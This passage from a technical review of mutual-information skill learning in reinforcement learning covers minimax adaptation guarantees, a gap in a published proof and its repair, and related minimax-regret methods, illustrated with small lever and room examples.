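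Earlier work argued for using large or continuous skill codes to learn very many skills. The theorem implies that this does not work in the idealized model, because beyond some number, new codes only duplicate skills the agent already has.

However, the regularity condition fails even in the earlier example of rooms with a left and a right door. With ten rooms, the optimal mean is uniform over the 20 dead ends, and all 1,024 vertices lie exactly log 2 (0.693 nats) from it. An agent that picks uniformly among all 1,024 policies reaches the maximum mutual information, and so does an agent with only two skills, "always left" and "always right".

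Changing the odds of the doors does not restore the condition. As long as each room has its own dead ends, a policy's divergence from the mean is a sum over rooms. The optimal mean is equally far from both doors in each room, so all the sums are equal. In such an environment the bound of |S| skills fails, and the agent could in principle learn every vertex. But the objective has the same value with two skills as with 1,024, so it does not reward learning the rest.

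### Two other objectives that miss vertices

Rewarding skills for being recognizable by their actions as well as their states, by maximizing I((s, a); z), does not always recover the optimal policies that maximizing I(s; z) leaves out. The counting argument allows up to |S| · |A| skills under this objective, but the extra skills can differ in their actions without covering any new state distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues give a numerical example with three states, four actions and seven policies, six of which lie at vertices of the set of state distributions. Maximizing either objective finds three of the six.

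Eysenbach and colleagues specify the example by a table of the share of time each policy spends on each state and action, rather than by the environment's transition probabilities. All 84 numbers in the table are positive, so every policy sometimes takes every action in every state. In a complete environment, such a policy cannot lie at a vertex of C unless all policies have the same state distribution. The example is therefore less general than it sounds, because it is about an agent that has to choose among seven given policies.

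The rooms example does not have this restriction. "Always left" and "always right" also maximize I((s, a); z), because every deterministic policy is log 2 from their mean on this measure too. The new objective therefore has a solution that uses only two of the 1,024 vertices as skills.

Including actions does help with the levers. Skills A and B never pull lever C, so their mean gives no weight to that action. A policy that pulls C therefore has infinite divergence from the mean, and the learner has to include C. The same reasoning applies in any environment, so under I((s, a); z) the skills together take every action in every state the agent can reach.

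Learning one policy for each reward function that rewards a single action in a single state also misses vertices, as the three-state counterexample in the previous section showed.

### What a missing vertex costs

Eysenbach and colleagues think the theorem casts doubt on using the skills for later tasks, at least by trying each one and keeping the best. However, the number of missed vertices does not determine how much return the agent loses. If the rewards for the three end states are independent draws from the same normal distribution, lever C is best only about 15% of the time, and the agent already has an optimal skill the other 85%.

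The loss depends on how far the missed vertex is from the mixtures of the skills. Let v be the missed vertex and q any mixture of the skills, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best skill earns at least as much as the mixture, so the regret is at most the difference between the returns of v and q. That difference is at most the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. For lever C and the mean (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the distance is 0.2, and the reward for end state 3 produces a regret of exactly 0.2. If C were (0.44, 0.44, 0.12) instead, it would still be a vertex that the learner misses, but the regret could not exceed 0.02.

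The equal-distance condition turns this into a general bound. No policy is farther than d_max from the mean, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. So for rewards between 0 and 1,

regret of the best skill ≤ √(d_max / 2).

For the levers, the bound is 0.394, about twice the true worst case. The bound is useful only when the agent has little influence over which states it visits, so that d_max is small. Once d_max reaches 2 nats, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information. Eight perfectly distinguishable skills are enough to push d_max past 2 nats.

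Skills that maximize mutual information can all earn much less than the best policy. Suppose there are ten rooms, each with ten doors, and every door leads to its own dead end. The ten skills "always door 1" to "always door 10" reach the maximum mutual information of log 10, or 2.303 nats. If the reward is 1 behind door 1 in the first room, door 2 in the second room and so on, and 0 elsewhere, the best policy earns 1. Each skill picks the right door in only one room out of ten, so it earns 0.1 on average.

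### Switching skills within an episode

All of this assumes that the agent picks one skill and follows it to the end. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level policy chooses which skill to run next during an episode. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that their skills may also perform suboptimally when used this way.

In the example with ten doors, a higher-level policy that sees which room it is in can switch from "always door 1" in the first room to "always door 2" in the second, and earn the full reward of 1. With ten skills, it can reproduce all ten billion deterministic policies. Switching also removes the problem in the counterexample with rewards for single actions, because one learned policy stays in state 1 and another stays in state 2, and the agent can choose between them according to where it is.

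The warning is correct for the levers. The agent makes only one choice that matters, and neither of its skills pulls C, so no sequence of skills pulls it either. In general, an agent that can switch skills at every step can reproduce a deterministic policy if, in each state the policy visits, some skill takes the same action. Maximizing I(s; z) does not ensure this, because the resulting skills may never take an action that leads to unremarkable states.

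As shown above, the skills that maximize I((s, a); z) together take every action in every reachable state. They are also vertices of the set of state-action distributions, and therefore deterministic policies, so each skill always takes the same action in a given state. A higher-level policy that can switch skills at every step can thus reproduce an optimal policy for any reward, even though the skills may cover only a tiny fraction of the vertices. But choosing a skill at every step is no easier than choosing an action at every step, so the agent gains little from having learned the skills. If the higher-level policy has to stay with each skill for several steps, it makes fewer and simpler choices, but it may again be unable to reproduce some optimal policies.

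The agent can also go beyond its skills by using generalized policy improvement, the rule that Alegre and colleagues use, to consider single actions that none of the skills takes. With A and B as the stored policies, the agent would find that pulling lever C is worth 0.3 under a reward for end state 3, and choose it. To predict this, it must have learned where C leads by trying it during practice, even though C did not become a skill.

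## Why the average of the skills is the minimax starting point

Lever C never becomes a skill, but an agent that starts by tossing a coin between A and B is closer to C (0.154 nats) than to either of its own skills (0.310 nats). By the second KKT condition, no policy in the environment is farther from the mean of the skills than the skills themselves are. This makes the mean a useful starting point when the agent can't predict which policy it will need. Information theorists working on data compression proved in the 1970s that every other starting point is farther from at least one policy than the mean is from any.

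### The price of not knowing the source

A code assigns a codeword to each possible message and saves space by giving likely messages short codewords. If message s has probability P(s), its codeword's ideal length is −log P(s) nats, ignoring the fact that real codewords have a whole number of bits, and the average length is the entropy of P. If the code is designed for a distribution Q but the messages follow P, the lengths are −log Q(s) and the average length exceeds the entropy by KL(P‖Q). Coding theorists call this excess the redundancy of the code.

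Suppose a clerk has to record which end state the agent reaches. The clerk knows the odds of each end state under each of the three levers, but not which lever the agent pulls. With a code designed for lever A, a record takes 0.639 nats on average if the agent pulls A and 2.095 nats if it pulls B. A code designed for B would take only 0.639 nats when the agent pulls B, so the redundancy is 1.456 nats. A code designed for the mixture (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) takes 0.949 nats on average under either A or B, a redundancy of 0.310 nats. Its redundancy under C is 0.154 nats.

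The smallest worst-case redundancy the clerk can achieve is called the minimax redundancy. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) reviews this theory and credits Gallager with the central result, that the minimax redundancy equals the capacity of a virtual channel whose input is the unknown source and whose output is the data. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits both Gallager and Ryabko, whose papers date from 1979. According to *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets*, earlier work had linked capacity to the maximin redundancy, where someone first fixes the probabilities of the sources and the designer then picks the best code for that mixture. Gallager showed that the two orders of choosing lead to essentially the same value.

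To apply the theorem to skills, put policies in place of sources and visited states in place of messages. Eysenbach and colleagues take it from the textbook by Cover and Thomas, *Elements of Information Theory*:

max over p(z) of I(s; z) = min over ρ of max over z of KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ).

The left side is the objective of mutual-information skill learning. On the right, someone picks a single distribution ρ over states and measures how far the farthest policy is from it. The ρ that makes this farthest distance smallest is the mean of the skills. The levers show how starting points compare:

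| Starting point | State distribution | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 1.456 | 0.479 | 1.456 |
| Always C | (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0 | 0.426 |
| A, B or C, equally often | (0.417, 0.417, 0.167) | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.054 | 0.328 |
| A or B, equally often | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.154 | 0.310 |

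The minimax starting point is central among the distributions the agent can reach, which is different from being spread evenly over the end states. An agent that tried to visit the end states as evenly as possible would always pull C, since no mixture of levers comes closer to one third each, but this would leave A and B 0.426 nats away.

### Two proofs

Most of the proof follows from the conditions in the previous section. Let p* be a distribution over policies that maximizes the mutual information, and let ρ̄ be the mean of its skills. By those conditions, every policy lies within d_max of ρ̄, where d_max is the maximum mutual information. Since ρ̄ is one of the candidates for ρ, the right side of the theorem is at most the left side.

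It remains to show that no other ρ does better. The farthest policy is at least as far from ρ as the skills are on average, and the average splits into two parts:

max over z of KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ) ≥ Σ_z p*(z) · KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ) = d_max + KL(ρ̄ ‖ ρ).

The equality comes from splitting the logarithm at ρ̄, as in the proof that skills lie at vertices. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the largest distance from any ρ is at least d_max, and it equals d_max only if ρ = ρ̄.

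This proof also shows that the worst case when starting from ρ instead of ρ̄ exceeds the optimum by at least KL(ρ̄ ‖ ρ). For an agent that pulls all three levers equally often, KL(ρ̄ ‖ ρ) is 0.018, which is the whole difference between 0.328 and 0.310 in the table. So a learner that ends up near the right mean does only slightly worse than the optimum.

*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives a different and more common proof that treats the problem as a game. One player picks ρ to make the distance small, and the other picks a policy to make it large. Letting the second player randomize over policies with probabilities p(z) doesn't change the value of the game, since an average never exceeds its largest term. The expected distance is linear in p(z) and convex in ρ, so by the minimax theorem the players can move in the opposite order. For a fixed p(z), the best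 ρ is the mean of the policies under p(z), and the expected distance from that mean is the mutual information. The player who picks p(z) therefore maximizes I(s; z).

The order of moves can matter in general, so the minimax theorem holds only under certain conditions. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* notes that Sion's standard version does not apply directly here because the divergence may be infinite, and gives a proof that works around this problem. It also shows that an optimal ρ always exists when the number of messages is finite. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) restates the theorem for prediction, with minimax error in place of redundancy, and requires the set of possible distributions to be compact and convex. The achievable set C is both, because it is a polytope.

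Merhav and Feder proved a stronger theorem, which is roughly that the minimax code is close to the best possible for most sources as well as for the worst one. "Most" is weighted by p*(z), and the theorem is informative only when the capacity is large. With two skills and a capacity of 0.310 nats, it's easy to do much better on one of them. Starting at A makes the distance to A zero, but the distance to B is then 1.456.

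### How pushing skills apart centres their mean

Mutual-information skill learning rewards skills for being far from their mean, so one might expect the mean to end up far from everything. Eysenbach and colleagues resolve this apparent paradox by following the mean, rather than the skills, during optimization.

In the idealized model the learner changes only the probabilities of the policies, and it gains by moving probability to the farthest one. But the mean is a weighted average of the policies, so when a distant policy gains weight, the mean moves towards it. Suppose a learner starts with most of its probability on lever A:

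| Probability of A | Probability of B | Distance from mean to A | Distance from mean to B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.774 | 0.208 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.130 | 0.581 | 0.266 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.211 | 0.431 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.310 |

The mutual information rises because B, the distant lever, gets more weight in the average distance, even as B gets closer. The largest distance falls, and since an average can't exceed its largest term, the two numbers meet at 0.310, where nothing is farther away than the average distance.

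In a practical algorithm like DIAYN, the skills move outwards, towards the vertices. Two skills pushed in opposite directions still have their mean between them, so this doesn't conflict with the average being the minimax starting point.

Eysenbach and colleagues compare the problem to facility location, in which a planner chooses the site that minimizes the distance to the farthest customer. That site depends only on the outermost customers. Likewise, the mean's position depends on A and B, and a small change in the odds of lever C would not move it.

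The smallest farthest distance is a kind of radius. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses this radius to compare the states in which an agent might begin. Each starting state has its own achievable set, and the radius of that set is the state's empowerment ("potential empowerment" in the paper). In the lever example, the start state has a positive radius, while each end state has a radius of zero because an agent there can no longer change anything. The paper's illustration is a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The top has the largest radius because the robot can take many different routes down from it.

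For environments with finitely many states, Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a reward drawn at random from a distribution that favours no direction. A larger radius therefore raises their lower bound, whereas in the minimax result it means a larger worst-case loss. The two results are compatible because an agent with more influence over its future has more to gain by adapting but may also have to move further from its starting distribution. The minimax result therefore can't be used to rank environments or starting states by how well prepared the agent is, only to rank starting distributions within one achievable set.

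### The adaptation game

The redundancy-capacity theorem involves no rewards. Theorem 4.1 of Eysenbach and colleagues, their main result, connects it to rewards by defining the cost of adapting:

cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* in C of { max over ρ⁺ in C of E_{ρ⁺}[r] − E_{ρ*}[r] + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) }.

The theorem then states that

min over ρ in C of max over r of cost(ρ, r) = max over p(z) of I(s; z),

and that the ρ which attains the minimum is the average state distribution of the skills.

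We can read the formula as a game with three moves. The agent first commits to an achievable initialization ρ. An adversary sees ρ and picks a reward r, which can assign any number to any state. The agent then sees r and moves to an achievable adapted distribution ρ*. The maximum over ρ⁺ only sets the benchmark for regret.

The agent minimizes an objective with two terms, regret and a KL penalty for moving away from its initialization, and the problem is pointless without both. Without the KL term, the agent could always move to the best policy with no penalty, so every initialization would be equally good and practice would be useless. Without the regret term, the agent would never move. With both, the agent has to weigh lower regret against moving further. The adversary also can't make the objective arbitrarily large by scaling up the reward, because the agent can always move all the way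 to ρ⁺, which reduces the regret to zero and leaves only KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), whatever the size of the reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues give two reasons for a KL term. It can guard against overfitting when the agent has only a few noisy samples of the reward, or it can represent the effort of learning the new task, under an idealized model of learning.

They also note a resemblance to meta-learning, in which an algorithm looks for network weights from which it can learn new tasks quickly. But a meta-learner trains on example tasks and usually aims for good average performance on new ones, whereas the skill learner has no example tasks and the theorem concerns its worst case.

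### The proof in four steps

The proof that Eysenbach and colleagues printed in their preprint of October 2021 works from the inside of the formula outwards.

The first step solves the adaptation problem for a given ρ and r. The return of ρ⁺ doesn't depend on ρ*, so the agent has to maximize E_{ρ*}[r] − KL(ρ* ‖ ρ). This is the converse problem that the duality formula solves, and the solution reweights the initialization exponentially by the reward:

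ρ*(s) = ρ(s) · exp r(s) / E_ρ[exp r].

Substituting this into the cost gives

cost(ρ, r) = max over ρ⁺ in C of E_{ρ⁺}[r] − log E_ρ[exp r].

Next, the proof maximizes over the adversary's reward r. The maximizations over r and ρ⁺ are now consecutive, so they can be done in either order, and the proof puts ρ⁺ first. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as an adversary who picks a policy and then a reward for which that policy is optimal. After the swap, ρ⁺ need not be optimal for r, but this doesn't change the maximum, because any pair with a suboptimal ρ⁺ has a smaller value than the pair with the best policy for r.

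The third step finds the worst reward for a given ρ⁺. The expression E_{ρ⁺}[r] − log E_ρ[exp r] is the one inside the duality formula, so its maximum over r is KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), and the maximizing reward is

r(s) = log(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)) + constant.

The remaining problem is min over ρ of max over ρ⁺ of KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), which is the right side of the redundancy-capacity theorem with every achievable distribution as a possible policy. Its value is the maximum mutual information, and the minimizing ρ is the mean of the skills. The theorem lets ρ be any distribution, while the agent's initialization must lie in C. This restriction doesn't change the minimum because the mean of the skills lies in C.

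### A missing constraint

The first step has a gap. The theorem requires the adapted distribution ρ* to be achievable, but the formula with exponential reweighting comes from a maximization over all distributions. Nothing ensures that some policy in the environment produces the result. (The counterexample and the repair that follow are not in the preprint.)

If the agent starts from the mean of the skills, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the reward is 10 in end state 3 and 0 elsewhere, reweighting moves 99.96% of the probability to end state 3, although no lever leads there more than 30% of the time. The imaginary agent earns 9.996, while the best real policy, lever C, earns 3. This gives a regret of −6.996, and adding the KL term of 2.298 gives a total of −4.70. When ρ* is achievable, regret and KL divergence are both at least zero, so the total can't be negative. The real agent does best to switch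 entirely to lever C, which gives zero regret and a KL term of 0.154.

Whether the formula fails depends on the size of the reward:

| Reward in end state 3 | Cost by the printed formula | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.106 | 0.154 |
| 3 | −0.168 | 0.154 |
| 10 | −4.70 | 0.154 |

For a reward of 1, the reweighted distribution is (0.384, 0.384, 0.232). The agent can produce it by mixing the levers, so the formula is correct. Above a reward of about 1.35, the reweighted distribution puts more probability on end state 3 than C can produce. The true cost then stops rising because the agent already uses only C, while the cost given by the printed formula falls without limit.

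### A proof that respects the constraint

The theorem still holds, and two bounds on the true cost are enough to prove it. Let D(ρ) be the distance from an initialization ρ to the farthest achievable distribution, which is the maximum of KL(q ‖ ρ) over q in C.

For the upper bound, suppose the agent adapts fully to the best policy ρ⁺. It can always do this, though another reply may be better, and its loss is then KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), which is at most D(ρ). With its best reply, the agent's loss is therefore at most D(ρ) for any reward.

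For the lower bound, drop the constraint that ρ* be achievable. A minimum over a larger set can only be smaller, so the printed formula is a lower bound on the true cost. Together,

max over ρ⁺ in C of E_{ρ⁺}[r] − log E_ρ[exp r] ≤ cost(ρ, r) ≤ D(ρ).

When the adversary chooses r, the maximum of the left side is D(ρ), by the second and third steps of the original proof. The worst-case true cost is bounded above and below by D(ρ), so it equals D(ρ). The rest of the argument follows from the redundancy-capacity theorem, as before.

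The printed formula is thus wrong for many rewards but right at the maximum. When the adversary picks r = log(ρ⁺/ρ), the exponential reweighting turns ρ into

ρ(s) · (ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)) = ρ⁺(s),

which is achievable because ρ⁺ is. The missing constraint would not have changed anything there.

The repaired argument holds for every initialization, not only the best one. The worst-case cost of starting at lever C, for example, is the 0.426 in the table of starting points. If ρ gives zero probability to a state that the agent could reach, D(ρ) is infinite, and so is the worst-case cost, because the adversary can put an ever larger reward in that state. The agent can't go there without an infinite KL divergence, and if it stays away, its regret grows with the reward. A starting point with a finite worst-case cost must therefore cover every reachable state, as the mean of the skills always does.

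### The worst case for lever A

At the mean of the skills, every skill is a farthest policy, so the adversary can aim at any of them. If it aims at lever A, its reward for the three end states is

(log(0.8/0.45), log(0.1/0.45), log(0.1/0.1)) = (0.575, −1.504, 0).

This is the reward that DIAYN would give skill A during training if its classifier were perfect. Every skill's training reward is likewise a worst-case reward for an agent that starts from the mean, so the agent has already practised a worst-case task.

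Under this reward A earns 0.310, C earns −0.325 and B earns −1.146, so the coin toss between A and B earns −0.418. An agent that does not adapt has a regret of 0.728 and a KL term of zero. An agent that moves halfway to A, to (0.625, 0.275, 0.1), has a regret of 0.364 and a KL term of 0.070, for a total of 0.434. An agent that moves all the way to A has zero regret and a KL term of 0.310. Moving all the way is the best reply, since the reweighting formula gives exactly (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

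In the worst case, then, the agent ends up with an optimal policy, and its only loss is the KL term. This holds for every reward that attains the worst case, including those of a different form. For such a reward, the smallest achievable sum of regret and the KL term is d_max. Moving fully to ρ⁺ gives a sum of at most d_max, so it is a best reply. The best reply is unique because the KL term is strictly convex in ρ*, so the agent moves to ρ⁺ and has no regret left.

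The theorem concerns regret plus KL divergence, and against the adversary's best choices only the divergence remains. The mean of the skills therefore minimizes the distance to the farthest policy. Eysenbach and colleagues are imprecise when they write, in the abstract of the conference version, that the skills provide an initialization "minimizing regret against adversarially-chosen reward functions". Against milder rewards, the agent accepts some regret. With a reward of 1 in end state 3, it moves only part of the way to C, and about half of the 0.141 is regret.

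With the constraint in place, the adversary doesn't need a finely tuned reward. If it puts a reward of 3 in end state 1 and nothing elsewhere, the agent moves all the way to lever A and loses 0.310 nats. Any reward there above log 8, or 2.08, has the same effect. The printed formula would make large rewards of this kind look harmless, because it turns negative for them too. The adversary can also announce its strategy in advance. If it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put a reward of 3 in end state 1 or end state 2, every initialization loses at least 0.310 nats on average, and the mean of the skills loses exactly that. This is the maximin form of the old coding result, in which the adversary fixes its mixture of tasks before the agent chooses where to start.

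An agent that starts from the minimax point, the mean of its skills, can still adapt to policies that skill learning misses. For example, an agent that starts from the mean of A and B can adapt to reach lever C, although C is not among its skills. In the environment with ten rooms and ten doors in each, the mean of the ten skills opens every door equally often, and each of the ten billion deterministic policies is log 10, or 2.303, nats away from it. As the reward behind one door in each room grows, the adapted policy's distance from the mean approaches 2.303 nats and its regret approaches zero.

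Adding more rooms would not raise that divergence, because it is averaged over rooms and the agent would visit each one proportionally less often. With a hundred rooms it would still be 2.303 nats, although an agent that learns by trial and error would have to find a hundred doors instead of ten.

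## What the minimax guarantee assumes

The theorem's penalty for adaptation depends on the distance between two state distributions and leaves out the search a real learner needs to get from one to the other. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The theorem also assumes that rewards can be arbitrarily large, that only the worst case matters, and that practice finds the exact optimum over all policies. The lever and hall calculations below test these assumptions and do not come from the cited papers.

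### Adaptation as one natural-gradient step

Once the reward is known, the theorem's agent multiplies each state's probability by exp r(s) and rescales the results to sum to one. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a single step of natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probability distribution, regardless of how the distribution is parameterized.

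To see why, write ρ(s) as proportional to exp θ(s), with one parameter for each state. The ordinary gradient of the return with respect to θ(s) is

ρ(s) · (r(s) − E_ρ[r]),

which is tiny for states that the agent rarely visits. The natural gradient multiplies this vector by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F = diag(ρ) − ρρᵀ. Since F · r is exactly the ordinary gradient, the natural gradient is r itself, up to a constant that doesn't affect ρ. A step of size 1 adds r(s) to θ(s), and this is the reweighting formula.

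Suppose the agent starts from the coin toss between levers A and B, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the reward is 1 in end state 3. The ordinary gradient is (−0.045, −0.045, 0.09), and a step of size 1 leads to (0.444, 0.444, 0.113). The natural gradient step leads to (0.384, 0.384, 0.232).

When no policy can produce the reweighted distribution ρ_r, the agent's best reply, by the duality formula, is the achievable distribution q with the smallest divergence from ρ_r. Adaptation is then a natural-gradient step followed by a projection onto the achievable set. With a reward of 10 in end state 3, the projection ends at lever C.

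Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of learning idealized because it assumes that the agent takes the step exactly. The model ignores how the agent collects data and estimates state distributions, and how it should change its policy parameters. They describe it as a very strong hypothetical algorithm that explores directly in the space of state distributions. To carry it out, a real agent would probably have to explore the environment and learn how each change in its parameters affects the states it visits.

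The standard natural policy gradient avoids this problem by measuring how much the agent's action probabilities change. The transition probabilities cancel when one compares two policies' probabilities for the same sequence of states and actions, so this quantity is much easier to estimate. But it can differ greatly from the change in the state distribution. Take the hall and garden again, with γ = 0.9, and an agent that leaves the hall with a fixed probability at each step:

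| Probability of leaving | Share of time in the hall | Change in action probabilities, in nats | Change in state distribution, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.01 to 0.1 | from 0.917 to 0.526 | 0.133 | 0.535 |
| from 0.5 to 0.9 | from 0.182 to 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.020 |

The third column weights the divergence between the action probabilities by the old policy's share of time in the hall. The first change is twice as large as the second when measured by actions, and 27 times as large when measured by states. A starting point that is close to every policy by one measure may therefore be far from some by the other.

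Lever C is an extreme case because the coin toss between A and B never pulls it, despite being only 0.154 nats from C when measured by states. An agent that adapts by raising and lowering the probabilities of its current actions can't learn to pull C unless something else makes it try C, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

### An algorithm that comes close

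Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, had already built a learner that resembles the theorem's agent. Their method, REPS, looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose state-action distribution satisfies the flow constraints and lies within a KL divergence ε of the distribution q(s, a) in the data. The solution is

π(a | s) ∝ q(s, a) · exp(δ(s, a)/η), with δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

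Here V(s) is a value for each state and s′ is the next state. The values are the multipliers of the flow constraints, so REPS accounts for where actions lead, unlike the reweighting in the preprint's proof. The agent finds V and η by minimizing a convex function that it can estimate from sampled transitions. Peters and colleagues point out that the natural policy gradient, by contrast, relies on a local approximation and so requires a small ε.

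REPS limits the divergence, whereas the theorem penalizes it. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) treats this as a slight difference that only changes the learning rate. Two other differences between REPS and the theorem matter more.

REPS takes many steps. If every intermediate distribution is achievable, k reweighting steps with the same reward produce the same distribution as one step with k times the reward, so longer training has the same effect as a larger reward.

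REPS also counts changes in actions. The theorem's proof also works for state-action distributions, but the best starting point is then the mean of the skills that maximize I((s, a); z). In the lever example, this mean pulls all three levers, and the coin toss between A and B has an infinite worst-case cost.

Peters and colleagues used REPS to choose among stored strokes for a simulated table-tennis robot. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, the system could quickly get stuck at about 39%. A better starting policy led to success rates of up to about 59%. So the starting point matters for a real learner of this kind, although the experiment compared starting policies that already differed in table-tennis skill and did not test one chosen without knowledge of the task.

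### Rewards of any size

The theorem gives one nat of divergence the same weight as one unit of reward. This weighting is arbitrary, but it makes no difference if rewards are unbounded. Suppose a nat counts as λ units of reward instead. Dividing the whole objective by λ gives the original problem with reward r/λ, and r/λ ranges over the same set of functions as r.

The KL penalty rate λ matters when rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and R, dividing them by λ gives rewards between 0 and B = R/λ. The best starting point depends on R and λ only through B.

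Two levers are enough to show the effect. Lever D always leads to end state 1, so its distribution is (1, 0). (It has nothing to do with the earlier lever D.) Lever E leads to either end state with equal probability, (0.5, 0.5). If the agent pulls D with probability p, the mean is ((1 + p)/2, (1 − p)/2), and the distances from the mean are

log(2/(1 + p)) for D and −½ · log(1 − p²) for E.

Levers D and E have equal KL divergence from their mean when D has weight p = 0.6. Mutual-information skill learning therefore mixes them 60:40, which gives a mean of (0.8, 0.2), and each lever's divergence from it is 0.223 nats.

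Now suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can't adapt. If the reward is 1 in end state 2 and 0 in end state 1, E earns 0.5 and the 60:40 mixture earns 0.2, so the mixture's regret is 0.30. If the rewards are swapped, its regret is 0.20. A 50:50 mixture reaches the end states with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and has a regret of 0.25 in both cases, the lowest worst-case regret possible. The theorem's recommended starting point therefore does not minimize worst-case regret for an agent that can't adapt.

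When the agent can adapt, the adversary's best choice is a reward of B in one of the two end states. Let x be the initial share of end state 1. A reward in end state 1 then costs the agent −log(x + (1 − x) · e^(−B)). A reward in end state 2 costs −B/2 − log(x · e^(−B) + 1 − x), until B is large enough for the agent to move all the way to E. From then on the cost stays at −½ · log(4x(1 − x)). The best starting point makes the two costs equal:

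| Ratio B | Best probability of D | Worst-case cost of the best start | Worst-case cost of 50:50 | Worst-case cost of 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.172 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.223 |
| 5 | 0.599 | 0.222 | 0.285 | 0.223 |
| unbounded | 0.600 | 0.223 | 0.288 | 0.223 |

When rewards are small, the agent barely changes its policy because the gain would not outweigh the KL penalty. Its loss is almost all regret, and the 50:50 mixture is nearly optimal. When rewards are large, the agent moves almost all the way to the best policy, so the KL term dominates its loss and the 60:40 mixture is better. The two mixtures are equally good at B = log 5, or about 1.61.

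Rewards need not always be unbounded for the mean of the skills to be exactly optimal. It is enough that the range includes the worst-case rewards r_z(s) = log(ρ(s | z)/ρ̄(s)) for all skills z, up to a constant, where ρ̄ is the mean of the skills. Let the adversary draw z with the optimal probability p*(z) and set the reward r_z. From any starting point ρ, the agent's average cost is at least

d_max − log Σ_s ρ(s) · Σ_z p*(z) · ρ(s | z)/ρ̄(s) = d_max − log 1 = d_max.

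For levers A, B and C, the worst-case rewards span a range of log 8, so the coin toss between A and B is optimal for any allowed reward range above 2.08. For lever D, the worst-case reward in end state 2 is log 0, which is minus infinity, so no finite range is enough.

The theorem also allows the reward to differ arbitrarily between neighbouring states. For continuous states, Ji and colleagues construct environments with any number of perfectly distinct skills whose state distributions all lie within an arbitrarily small region. The mutual information grows without limit as skills are added, but if the reward varies smoothly, all the skills earn nearly the same return. Those skills would be valuable if an adversary could put a huge reward on one spot and none beside it, but few real tasks have such rewards.

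### Minimax regret without adaptation

Minimax regret, the criterion that favoured the 50:50 mixture, is older than skill learning. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested it for decisions under uncertainty, though he did not endorse it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to an agent whose designer knows only roughly what the reward is. The agent chooses a state-action distribution, an adversary chooses a reward from a bounded set, and the agent can't change its choice afterwards.

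The reward must be bounded because regret grows in proportion to it. Without a bound, an adversary could make a fixed policy's regret infinite unless the policy was optimal for every reward. The theorem of Eysenbach and colleagues needs no bound because its agent can adapt.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest regret that a starting point ρ can have against a policy is the total variation distance between them. Plain minimax regret therefore picks the ρ whose total variation distance to the farthest policy is smallest, while skill learning uses the KL divergence. In the example with levers A, B and C, both criteria pick the coin toss between A and B. Its worst-case regret is 0.35, compared with 0.45 for always pulling C, and no other mixture does better.

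To compute a minimax-regret policy, Regan and Boutilier alternate between two programs. The first finds the policy with the least regret against a short list of rewards. The second finds the reward that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list, and the process stops when no reward gives more regret than those already listed. The second search is slow, so exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) instead enumerates the policies that are optimal for some reward, in time proportional to their number. In the environment with twenty rooms and two doors per room, there are over a million such policies. Skill learning avoids the enumeration, but it approximates the starting point for large rewards.

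A user's answers to questions can also narrow a bounded set of rewards. Regan and Boutilier's program asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reward for an action in some state is at least a given number, and concentrates on rewards that affect the regret. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. The intervals of possible rewards still had about two thirds of their original total length, so the user never had to specify most of the reward. The theorem about skills doesn't cover this gradual narrowing, because its agent learns the whole reward at once.

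Another option is to prepare several policies and choose one when the task becomes known. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study this for a finite list of possible environments, which may differ in rewards and dynamics. They restrict the agent to deterministic policies and prove that finding the best set is NP-hard even when the set has only one policy. In their benchmarks, adding a second policy always gave the largest drop in regret, often to near zero.

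With rewards between 0 and 1, the best single lever of the three is C, with a worst-case regret of 0.45. Having both A and B to choose from reduces it to 0.20, and having all three reduces it to zero. A and B are the skills that mutual information selects, and they are the best pair here even without further adaptation.

### The worst case rather than the average

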